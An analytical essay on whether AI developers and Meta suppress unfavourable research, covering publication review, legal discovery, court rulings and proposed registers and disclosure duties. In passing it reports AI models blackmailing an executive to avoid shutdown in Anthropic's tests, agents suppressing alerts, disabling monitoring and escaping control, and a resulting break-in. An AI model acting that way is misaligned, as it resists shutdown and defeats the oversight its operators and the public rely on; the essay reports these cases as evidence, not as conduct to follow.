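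A company could also compare how its reviewers treat favorable and unfavorable results about its models. If they approve a paper in which its model resists an attack but block one with the same technical detail in which the model fails, the detail can't be the reason for the block. To make this comparison, the company would need to record each paper's result, the changes reviewers demanded and the reason they gave. Reviewers who had to record their reasons would probably block fewer papers for making the company look bad.

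## Are unwelcome findings held back?

Developers do hold back some unwelcome findings. Google's reviewers softened papers about the company's own products in 2020, and scientists at Google DeepMind later said the company had held back work that showed its models doing worse than others. It is much harder to tell whether developers do this often enough to give the public a false picture of what their researchers know. Former employees have complained about the practice, but developers have also published some very damaging results about their own models, and we can't tell from either what share of unwelcome findings is published.

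### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as the jobs it might replace. The magazine had four sources, and at least two members of the economic research team had quit in frustration, according to Landymore. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Landymore paraphrases this as "propaganda arm", which is harsher than the quoted words.

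Cunningham's message is good evidence that the tension existed, because he had done the work and was writing to colleagues who could have contradicted him. But in the few words that became public, he doesn't accuse anyone of burying a particular result. Neither eWeek nor Landymore nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a study that OpenAI refused to publish.

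An economist who had worked with OpenAI told *WIRED* anonymously that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its technology. This could happen without censorship if managers assigned the economists questions likely to have flattering answers. One of the team's findings was that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Tom Cunningham, who now works at the nonprofit METR, co-wrote OpenAI research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his METR staff profile. The work OpenAI published may therefore be sound and still leave out what the economists most wanted to say.

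OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told *WIRED* that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. That expansion does little to show that OpenAI isn't suppressing research, because a larger team can publish more papers and still leave out unfavorable findings.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff on Slack that he didn't want the company to avoid hard subjects, but that it had put AI into the world and "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes." Taken literally, this allows a study of job losses. But an economist who finds that AI will eliminate many jobs is unlikely to have a remedy ready, and most of the possible remedies would have to come from governments. If managers required a remedy before publication, the most alarming studies would have the most trouble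 meeting that requirement. Kwon's message doesn't set such a requirement, but a cautious manager could read it that way.

The economists' place in the organisation makes the complaint more plausible. They worked under Chatterji, who reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo. Lehane became known for his work in political damage control. An executive whose job is to win over governments has an obvious interest in what the company tells them about unemployment, and Lehane could influence the economists' priorities. He therefore had a conflict of interest, though that doesn't show he ever stopped a paper.

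OpenAI has since invited outsiders to study questions that could produce unwelcome findings. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) offered economists grants of $25,000, access to data on how people use its products, and $7,500 a month for a research assistant. The first topic listed was AI's effect on the labour market, including which occupations are losing work. Others included who isn't benefiting from AI and whether AI concentrates power in a few firms. These topics suggest that OpenAI wasn't looking only for good news.

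The economists keep their independence in study design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI. The company gives four reasons: accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". An outsider could check the first three fairly easily, but "appropriate context" could mean adding a missing caveat or adding positive material about productivity. Having academics involved should still help. OpenAI also brings in part-time economists in residence who hold university posts, and a professor with a job elsewhere risks less by complaining.

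### The cost of getting a paper through

Miles Brundage, whose 2024 departure often appears in the same articles as Cunningham's, gave several reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote that the publishing constraints had "become too much", which is the reason Gizmodo reports. He also wrote that he wanted to be less biased and that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

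He also thought it was reasonable for companies to set some limits on publication, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. But he said OpenAI had become so prominent, and its staff reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he couldn't publish on all the topics he cared about. He didn't mention any specific finding that someone had blocked. In the same post, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

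Brundage's statement is probably the most reliable testimony about OpenAI's publication review, because he signed it and conceded so much to the company. But it is mainly evidence that review takes a lot of time and effort. This can distort what the public learns even if every reviewer is fair. If a critical policy paper takes three months of argument and a favourable one takes three weeks, a researcher with limited time will publish fewer critical papers without any being rejected.

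A chief executive's anger can have a similar effect. Fortune (2024) recalled Sam Altman's anger over a paper critical of OpenAI by Helen Toner, then a member of its board. Toner worked at Georgetown University, so OpenAI's reviewers couldn't block the paper, but an OpenAI employee who heard about Altman's reaction would have had good reason to choose another subject.

### DeepMind and human extinction

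In September 2026, Vishal Maini, who once worked in communications at DeepMind, described the company's silence on extinction risk. In that job, he was well placed to know what the company preferred not to discuss with the press, but probably less so to know what its scientists had found.

A 2022 episode fits his account. DeepMind researcher Marcus Hutter and colleagues at Oxford published a peer-reviewed paper arguing that AI could plausibly wipe out humanity. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reported that DeepMind distanced itself from the paper. The paper was already out by then, so DeepMind was refusing to endorse a finding rather than trying to hide it.

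Any silence had ended by the following year, when Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, joined Altman and Dario Amodei in signing a statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The statement was published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Lila Ibrahim, another DeepMind executive, also signed it, and discussed the danger in an August 2026 article by Fortune (2026). DeepMind's long safety paper of April 2025 gave the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear example of severe harm, although Fortune (2025) noted that the paper didn't specifically explain how AGI might cause extinction.

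After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, two current employees publicly backed some of what he had said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

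These statements make it hard to argue that developers now forbid all talk of extinction, but they show much less about how developers treat research results. An executive can say that AI might kill everyone while withholding the results of a test in which the company's current model ignored its instructions. The general warning may harm the company less than those results would, because it applies equally to every competitor.

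Testimony from DeepMind may also be scarce because some of its British contracts impose a lifetime ban on criticising Google. Google no longer bans new hires from criticising it after they leave, but existing contracts are unchanged, according to IBTimes UK. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes one employee as saying that the public often learns about harms from AI only because staff speak out.

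British law overrides such a clause when a worker reports something like a crime or a danger to health. The clause might still apply to a worker who reports that a manager shelved a study in which Gemini did worse than a rival. The small number of named witnesses from DeepMind is therefore poor evidence that its researchers have few complaints.

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies "possess substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and can't do. They didn't think the companies would share it voluntarily, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. The companies almost certainly do have such information, but what they leave unpublished also includes trade secrets, half-finished tests and results that turned out to be wrong.

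### Bad news that developers published

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by giving them control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

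The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail, so the figures don't predict how often Claude would blackmail a real customer. The figures are still awkward for Anthropic because its model tied for the worst result in a comparison with competitors' models.

Anthropic has also published reports on the risk that its models could secretly sabotage the work of people who rely on them. The first, in 2025, concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The report is more candid than a press release, but its main conclusion was acceptable to the company.

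On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI admitted that the model had become harder to monitor. This probably hurt the company more than a bad finding in an optional paper would have, because customers were then deciding whether to use the model. But OpenAI had promised to publish its test results for major releases, so leaving out a bad result would have been riskier than never writing an optional paper.

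These three cases show that developers sometimes publish findings that don't flatter them. All three concern how a model behaves in tests, which suggests that bad news is easiest to publish when it is a technical problem the company can say it is working on. A finding that the product is putting people out of work, or that a competitor's model is safer, is harder to present that way.

Companies also differ in what they find unwelcome. Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, while OpenAI's economists complained about limits on publishing similar findings. David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would favour it. If he was right, alarming research helps Anthropic, and publishing it is less of a sacrifice than it looks. The hostile coverage of the blackmail study suggests that publishing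 it did hurt the company, but a finding that would drive its customers to OpenAI would be a better test of its openness.

### A biased record can contain many critical papers

Suppose a company's researchers finish 100 studies, 60 favourable to the company and 40 unfavourable. Reviewers approve 90% of the favourable studies and half of the unfavourable ones, so the company publishes 54 favourable papers and 20 unfavourable ones, 74 in all. Unfavourable findings make up 40% of the finished studies but only 27% of the published papers. A reader may still be impressed that the company published 20 papers criticising itself.

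Readers can't detect the bias from the papers alone. If a second company finished 73 favourable studies and 27 unfavourable ones, and approved about 74% of each kind, it would publish the same number of each as the first.

| | Selective company | Even-handed company |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable studies finished | 60 | 73 |
| Unfavourable studies finished | 40 | 27 |
| Favourable studies published | 54 (90%) | 54 (74%) |
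| Unfavourable studies published | 20 (50%) | 20 (74%) |
| Unfavourable share of published papers | 27% | 27% |

The percentages could also understate the bias. If reviewers approve the mildest half of the unfavourable studies, readers will see 20 moderately bad results and none of the most serious ones. If reviewers also soften some of those 20, as Google's reviewers did with its paper on recommendation systems, readers may count them as favourable.

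A lower approval rate for unfavourable studies doesn't prove bad faith. Alarming results sometimes come from a faulty test, and a careful company will take longer to check them. To tell caution from suppression, an investigator would need to compare studies of similar quality and check whether the delayed ones were eventually published.

### Counting what companies publish

Two studies have counted developers' safety papers and sorted them by subject. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted 80 papers into nine approaches. Subjects with few or no papers included the safety of AI systems that interact with each other, and experiments in which researchers deliberately build a misaligned model to study it.

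*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, the researchers identified 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which happen before a model's release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use the product, such as bias. The researchers also found large gaps in work on medicine, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

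This pattern would appear if companies buried studies of harm to their customers. It would also appear if they had stopped doing such studies, as Meta might have done after it broke up its Responsible AI team, or had moved the results from papers into system cards. Delaney and colleagues saw part of this problem. They knew companies might have good reasons to keep some research secret, so they also considered how much incentive each company had to work on a subject, whatever it had published.

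Sorting papers by subject also leaves out the direction of their results. Ten papers on bias could all report that a company's model has very little of it. A comparison with universities would help more if researchers recorded each paper's result as well as its topic. If company and university teams ran similar tests on the same models, and the companies' papers were consistently more favourable, that would be good evidence of selection, though the companies might have chosen which questions to study rather than which results to publish. Few university teams could provide a comparison for studies that need private data on how customers use a chatbot.

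### A register of studies begun

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias because a regulator had a list of trials that included the unpublished ones. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used the American drug regulator's files on 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published, and another 11 were published in a way that Turner's team thought made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator's figure was 51%.

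An AI developer could make it possible to check whether it publishes favourable results more often than unfavourable ones by keeping a register of the studies its researchers begin. Each entry would need the question, the model tested, the start date, the result, and whether and when the company published it. Someone outside the research and communications teams should classify each result as favourable or unfavourable without knowing whether reviewers had approved the paper. The register should also include proposals that managers refused, since Google's sensitive topics review could stop a project before it started.

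AI researchers try out far more small ideas than drug companies do, and nobody would register every small experiment. A company could limit the register to projects that take more than, say, a month of someone's time or need special access to data. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a rival can learn what the company is building from even the title of a study. An outside body could hold the full register in confidence and publish only the approval rates and delays for favourable and unfavourable studies.

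A register would still miss the studies that researchers never proposed because they expected trouble. In the earlier example, suppose researchers never proposed 16 of the 40 studies that would have turned out unfavourable. Reviewers approve half of the remaining 24, so the company publishes 12 unfavourable papers out of 66, or 18%. The register would reveal the reviewers' bias but not the 16 missing studies. Confidential interviews with researchers might uncover some of them.

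OpenAI already collects much of the information needed to tell whether findings are held back from the outside economists it funds. Their proposals must include a research question, a method, milestones, a list of analyses they won't do, and conditions that would count as failure. OpenAI requires at least one written output from each project, but a memo is enough, so a project could meet its obligations without publishing any results. The company planned to choose the projects by the end of July 2026, and the longest are supposed to take a year. If it published the list of projects, anyone could check in late 2027 which had produced a public paper.

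## How does legal risk affect what is studied and disclosed?

A company that kept a register of its safety studies would probably have to hand it over if someone sued over a harm the studies had examined. American courts require each side to give the other its relevant internal documents before trial, in a process called discovery. A jury may then see a researcher's slides, colleagues' messages about them, and the draft a manager rejected. Company lawyers know this, so they may take an interest in a study before it begins.

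### How a study becomes evidence

Plaintiffs want internal research mainly because it can prove what a company knew. Many of their claims are for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A company can be negligent for not knowing about a danger it should have known about, but the plaintiff then needs expert witnesses to testify about what a competent company would have found. If the company's own staff documented the danger in a study, much of that testimony is unnecessary.

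Knowing about a danger can also make losing a lawsuit more expensive, because the company may owe punitive damages, which are meant to punish it, on top of compensatory damages for the victim's loss. In California, a plaintiff has to prove malice, oppression or fraud to get punitive damages, which is easier when the company had read about the danger and sold the product anyway. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million for failing to warn a plaintiff about the risks of using their platforms. Half of that was punitive, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

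An unpublished study can also be evidence that a company's marketing was deceptive. State consumer protection laws forbid companies to mislead customers, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors about matters important to an investment. If a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own researchers have evidence that it isn't, their study helps prove that the claim was false and that someone at the company had reason to know. Anthropic has had far more investors who could bring a securities case since its shares began trading in November 2026.

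### When ignorance is cheaper

These rules can discourage research. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new chatbot feature harms some users. The company would pay $50 million in damages for harm it didn't know about and $200 million for harm it did. A study to find out whether the feature is harmful costs $1 million.

A company that skips the study expects to pay 20% of $50 million, or $10 million. If engineers can remove the harm for $20 million, running the study lowers the expected cost to $5 million, which includes $1 million for the study and a 20% chance of paying for the fix. But if the fix costs $80 million, studying and fixing costs $17 million on average, so skipping the study is cheaper. Running the study and ignoring a bad result would cost even more, at $41 million on average.

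| Expected cost | Fix costs $20M | Fix costs $80M | Fix costs $80M, and failure to test raises damages to $150M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | $10M | $10M | $30M |
| Study, then fix if needed | $5M | $17M | $17M |
| Study, then ignore a bad result | $41M | $41M | $41M |

The company stops wanting the study once the fix costs more than $45 million. Legal risk therefore most discourages research that might uncover a problem that is expensive to fix. Lawyers have little reason to object when an evaluator looks for gaps in a filter, because an engineer can probably close them in a week. They have much more reason to object to a study of whether a popular feature makes users emotionally dependent, because the remedy may be to remove the feature.

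The company's choice can also be bad for everyone else. If a fix costs $80 million and would prevent $150 million of harm to users, it is worth making, but the company compares its cost with what it expects to pay in court.

Courts can give the company a financial reason to run the study by treating failure to test as a wrong in itself. If that raises damages for a company that did not test to $150 million, skipping the study costs $30 million on average, and running it is again the cheaper option, even with the expensive fix. American law already does this partly. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must keep up with expert knowledge of their products and test them. Courts have not settled how far such rules apply to AI models.

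Remaining ignorant is harder for a company than the example assumes, because customers complain, outsiders run their own tests, and employees write to each other about what they notice. An email in which a manager rejects a study for fear of the answer could look worse to a jury than the study would have. A developer also can't quietly skip tests it has promised in its safety framework, such as those for hacking ability. The studies most likely to be dropped are optional ones about mental health, jobs or dependence, which rarely correspond to a threshold in the framework.

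Safety studies are often ambiguous, and an early finding stays in the company's files even if it later proves wrong. A lawyer who asks researchers to check an alarming result before circulating it may be trying to prevent a mistake.

### What lawyers can keep out of court

Legal privilege keeps confidential communications out of discovery when a client is seeking legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia explained in the October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that the privilege lets clients speak frankly, which gives their lawyers a chance to talk them out of breaking the law. The party that claims the privilege must prove that it applies.

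Attorney-client privilege covers the conversation with the lawyer but not the underlying facts. If a lawyer tells a researcher to drop a survey question, the advice may stay secret, but the lawyer's comments don't make the earlier draft privileged. In-house lawyers also give business advice, which the privilege doesn't cover. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to broadly block a former Meta researcher's testimony about his communications with company lawyers, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

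A company can have its lawyers commission a sensitive study so that they can advise on the results. This makes it more likely that attorney-client privilege will keep the study secret. The company can lose that protection by sharing the results beyond the people who need the advice, so an engineer who could have fixed the problem may never see them. Privilege also makes it hard for outsiders to check what lawyers said about a safety decision, such as the exemption from review that Sam Altman allegedly claimed for GPT-4 Turbo.

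Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses attorney-client privilege by using a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Courts in the District of Columbia extend the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. Someone seeking the documents must show probable cause, which is much less than proof that the misconduct took place.

### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

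Some of the best evidence of lawyers trying to change research comes from Meta, and it concerns social media rather than AI models. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under the District's consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents during discovery, then tried to take them back, claiming they were privileged. They contained messages between researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a related federal case over teenagers' mental health.

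In two of the documents, researchers relayed advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. A third document recorded lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. In the fourth, researchers discussed legal advice on their planned presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

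Williams ruled that Meta couldn't use privilege to withhold the documents. She found probable cause to believe that the company had sought and followed advice to obscure its potential liability, but wrote that she had not decided whether it had done so. Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that no one had deleted or destroyed any research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

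Two courts in California, one federal and one state, considered the same documents and found that the exception did not apply. The federal court reasoned that Meta had not destroyed evidence, because it had kept versions of the study and the slides from before and after the lawyers' advice (Berman 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). The court ordered Meta to hand over the versions it hadn't yet produced, which would let the plaintiffs see what had changed.

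The federal court's findings clear Meta of destroying evidence, on the record before it, but they don't show that the company's lawyers had no influence on the research. In two documents, researchers had discussed a change to a study proposal that they didn't end up making. Another document recorded discussions with lawyers about redesigning the study. The slides for executives did change after Meta's lawyers suggested edits, so executives may have seen a milder presentation than the one the researchers first wrote. A court can recover the original years later, but by then the executives have already made their decisions.

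Business groups thought Williams had gone much too far. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that almost any advice on reducing legal risk could count as obscuring liability. Lawyers routinely tell employees to label opinions as opinions and to avoid phrases like "this is negligence". The groups also argue that companies that can't rely on privilege will be less frank with their lawyers and may get worse advice on how to obey the law.

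That objection is persuasive for advice about careless wording, since an engineer's exaggeration can mislead a jury, but much less so for advice to remove an accurate finding because an investigator might use it. In July 2026, the District's appeals court declined to intervene, holding that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That is a demanding test, so the court didn't necessarily agree with her.

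The state court's ruling in California may matter more to AI developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote it, the ruling protects lawyers' advice on future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. If other courts take the same view, a lawyer could advise an AI developer against studying a danger, and the advice would stay secret. A plaintiff could still tell the jury that the company never did the study.

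### Stopped studies and jury verdicts

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Sattizahn said a superior had then ordered researchers to delete the evidence.

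Meta said the allegations relied on selectively leaked documents and created a false picture. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including work on young people's safety. That number is weak evidence because it leaves out the proposals Meta refused. Meta also cited privacy laws that can require a company to delete data about young children collected without a parent's consent. Those laws could explain the deletion of a recording, but they don't explain why researchers couldn't keep an anonymous note of what the family had said.

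Court filings unsealed that November described an older study, Project Mercury. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using its platforms. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs in the federal case allege that Meta then stopped the project and withheld the result, although some of its researchers thought the finding was valid.

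Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. This is a reasonable concern, since the participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better because they had read bad things about it. But Meta could have designed a better study. A company that wanted to know the answer would normally follow a suggestive pilot with a known weakness by doing more research.

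Juries heard a great deal about Meta's internal research in 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its platforms. It ordered the company to pay $375 million (Newsday, 2026). A Los Angeles jury returned its verdict the next day. Meta disagreed with the New Mexico verdict, said it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers and planned to appeal (WTOP, 2026).

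Within days of the verdicts against Meta, CNBC's Jonathan Vanian asked whether AI developers would decide that studying how their products affect users wasn't worth the risk. In *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Currier (2026) quotes Vanian's report that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in this research and now had to consider whether to keep funding it or suppress it. According to TechDefused, Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said that Meta's research teams no longer seemed to have the freedom they once had.

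The verdicts can't have caused most of that change. Vanian reported that Meta began restricting its research teams a few years earlier, after Frances Haugen, an employee, leaked internal documents in 2021. Fear of leaks may therefore have harmed research as much as fear of lawsuits did. Boland had left the company, so his view of its current research was secondhand. No AI developer is publicly known to have cancelled a study because of the verdicts, though a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

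Evidence from a later trial suggests that much of the legal risk came from the gap between Meta's research and its public statements. In August 2026, four states took Meta to trial on behalf of a larger group. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Meta, testified that internal studies found young users were exposed to harm far more often than the company admitted publicly, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*. The states also questioned the head of Instagram about his promotion of "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation*.

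Meta could have reduced its risk of a deception claim by publishing the figure or promoting the feature less. Neither step would have protected it from a claim that the apps themselves were dangerous. Lawyers trying to prevent deception claims should therefore review a company's advertising as well as its research.

Meta settled during the trial's second week without admitting wrongdoing. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether competitors accept similar terms.

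### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His complaint is partly that OpenAI said too little. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and fraudulent business practices. No court has tested these allegations.

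Bonta's deception claim concerns OpenAI's public statements about its own testing. His office says the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. His office also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

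To prove deception, Bonta will need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew when the company made those assurances. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the company underestimated what the escaped model could do. If so, the company may have believed its assurances, which would suggest carelessness more than deceit. Test results and messages from before July 2026 could show which it was, and Bonta can request them in discovery.

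Some of his evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. He also cited research, published a month later, that found more capable models harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude that not publishing such findings is safer.

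Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI didn't disclose. His office opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. According to the complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes, OpenAI replied with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms. Bonta's office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about them.

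OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In September it had also published an incident-disclosure framework that favours transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

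Pusateri also said OpenAI had shared information constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint. A judge could resolve much of this dispute by comparing the state's questions with the documents OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may have good reasons to redact details that would help an attacker, but those reasons wouldn't justify withholding the number, dates and severity of the incidents from an investigator who could keep them confidential.

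Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, and pay penalties. If he wins because of OpenAI's silence, other developers will have a reason to disclose more to investigators, but their lawyers may become more wary of publication if he wins mainly by quoting OpenAI's research.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The state's claims include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. If he can prove that, withholding the warnings will have increased OpenAI's legal risk.

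### Protecting companies that investigate themselves

Lawmakers could reduce companies' legal risk from internal research by preventing its use in court. Some American courts have protected "self-critical analysis", meaning an organisation's candid reviews of its own mistakes. The idea dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, a 1970 case about hospital staff meetings, but many courts have since refused to apply it or applied it only narrowly. In 2005, Congress gave hospitals firmer protection for certain safety information they collect for outside patient safety organisations.

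This protection would do little in the earlier example when the fix costs $80 million. A company that could hide the study from a jury would rather pay $50 million in damages than make the fix. It would also have no reason to spend $1 million on a study it didn't plan to act on. Protection would help more when a company wants a study for another reason, such as improving its product, and fear of a lawsuit is the main obstacle.

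People harmed by a product, and the attorneys general who sue on their behalf, could object to shielding internal safety research from discovery because they would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect only researchers' opinions about what went wrong. Companies would then have less to fear from an employee's speculation but would still have to turn over test results.

Safe harbours reduce a company's liability if it meets set conditions, and can do so without keeping information secret. American aviation has a limited version for individuals, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill that would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers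 published technical information about their models.

A safe harbour's conditions determine whether it makes anyone safer. If testing alone removed all liability, the company in the example could spend $1 million on the study and leave the harm in place. A better condition would require the company to fix a serious problem or at least warn users. Companies may object that such conditions are too vague to rely on, and injured users may object to losing compensation even when the company met them. The law could partly answer the users' objection by removing only punitive damages and leaving compensation available.

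### Duties to test and disclose

A duty to test removes the advantage of not knowing about a risk more directly, because a company that doesn't test faces a penalty. Developers have opposed broad versions of this duty. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to plan tests for catastrophic risks and take reasonable care to prevent them. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

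Test design is a harder problem than either of those objections. Evaluators have fairly clear ways to measure whether a model can exploit software flaws, but no equally accepted test of whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. A company required to test for dependence could run a small, short study that is unlikely to find anything. Regulators would therefore need to set a minimum sample size and duration, and revise them as methods improve.

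A duty to disclose results can backfire if there is no duty to test. Suppose the fix in the example costs $20 million, but the company must also publish any bad result, which would lose it $30 million in sales. Studying now costs $11 million on average, compared with $10 million for not studying, so the company skips a study it would otherwise have run. In a 2012 paper on product risks, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that companies may gather less information when they must disclose it, because they can no longer stay silent about bad news.

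If failing to test raised a company's damages to $150 million, the company would choose to run the study, at an expected cost of $11 million, rather than skip it, at an expected cost of $30 million, even if it had to disclose the results. The duties to test and to disclose therefore work better together. California's law on frontier models already requires some disclosure, but it focuses on catastrophic risks and covers few of the studies that Meta's lawyers worried about.

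Companies can fairly object to publishing trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but they have less reason to object to giving that information to a regulator in confidence. American manufacturers of consumer products already have to report substantial hazards to a federal safety commission, normally within 24 hours of learning about them. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to report a dangerous result quickly and later publish a version without the sensitive details.

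Meta's settlement allows an independent auditor to examine the company's data, internal documents and communications, and to report concerns to a committee of attorneys general, according to Bansal and Hendrix. Meta must correct serious weaknesses but doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, objected that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents were unlikely to see the data.

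A separate court order would bar Meta from making misleading claims about its safety features. According to Mondaq, the attorneys general could enforce it without proving a new breach of consumer law. If an auditor found another feature that only 1.8% of teenagers used, the finding could therefore help them challenge an advertisement for it. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta complies with the settlement. If a lawyer talked a researcher out of studying some other danger, there would probably be nothing for the auditor to find.

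## How do revenue and competition affect safety decisions?

A lawsuit over a dangerous product may take years to cost a company anything, but a late launch costs it sales immediately. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). That is roughly $185 million a day, so if a new model would raise sales by 10%, each week of delay would cost Anthropic about $130 million in revenue. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in November, while OpenAI has reportedly told investors that its revenue is running at $50 billion a year and may list its own shares in 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

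Delaying a model costs a company more when it has close rivals, because its customers may leave instead of waiting. A company with no rivals would recover most of the lost revenue once it released the model.

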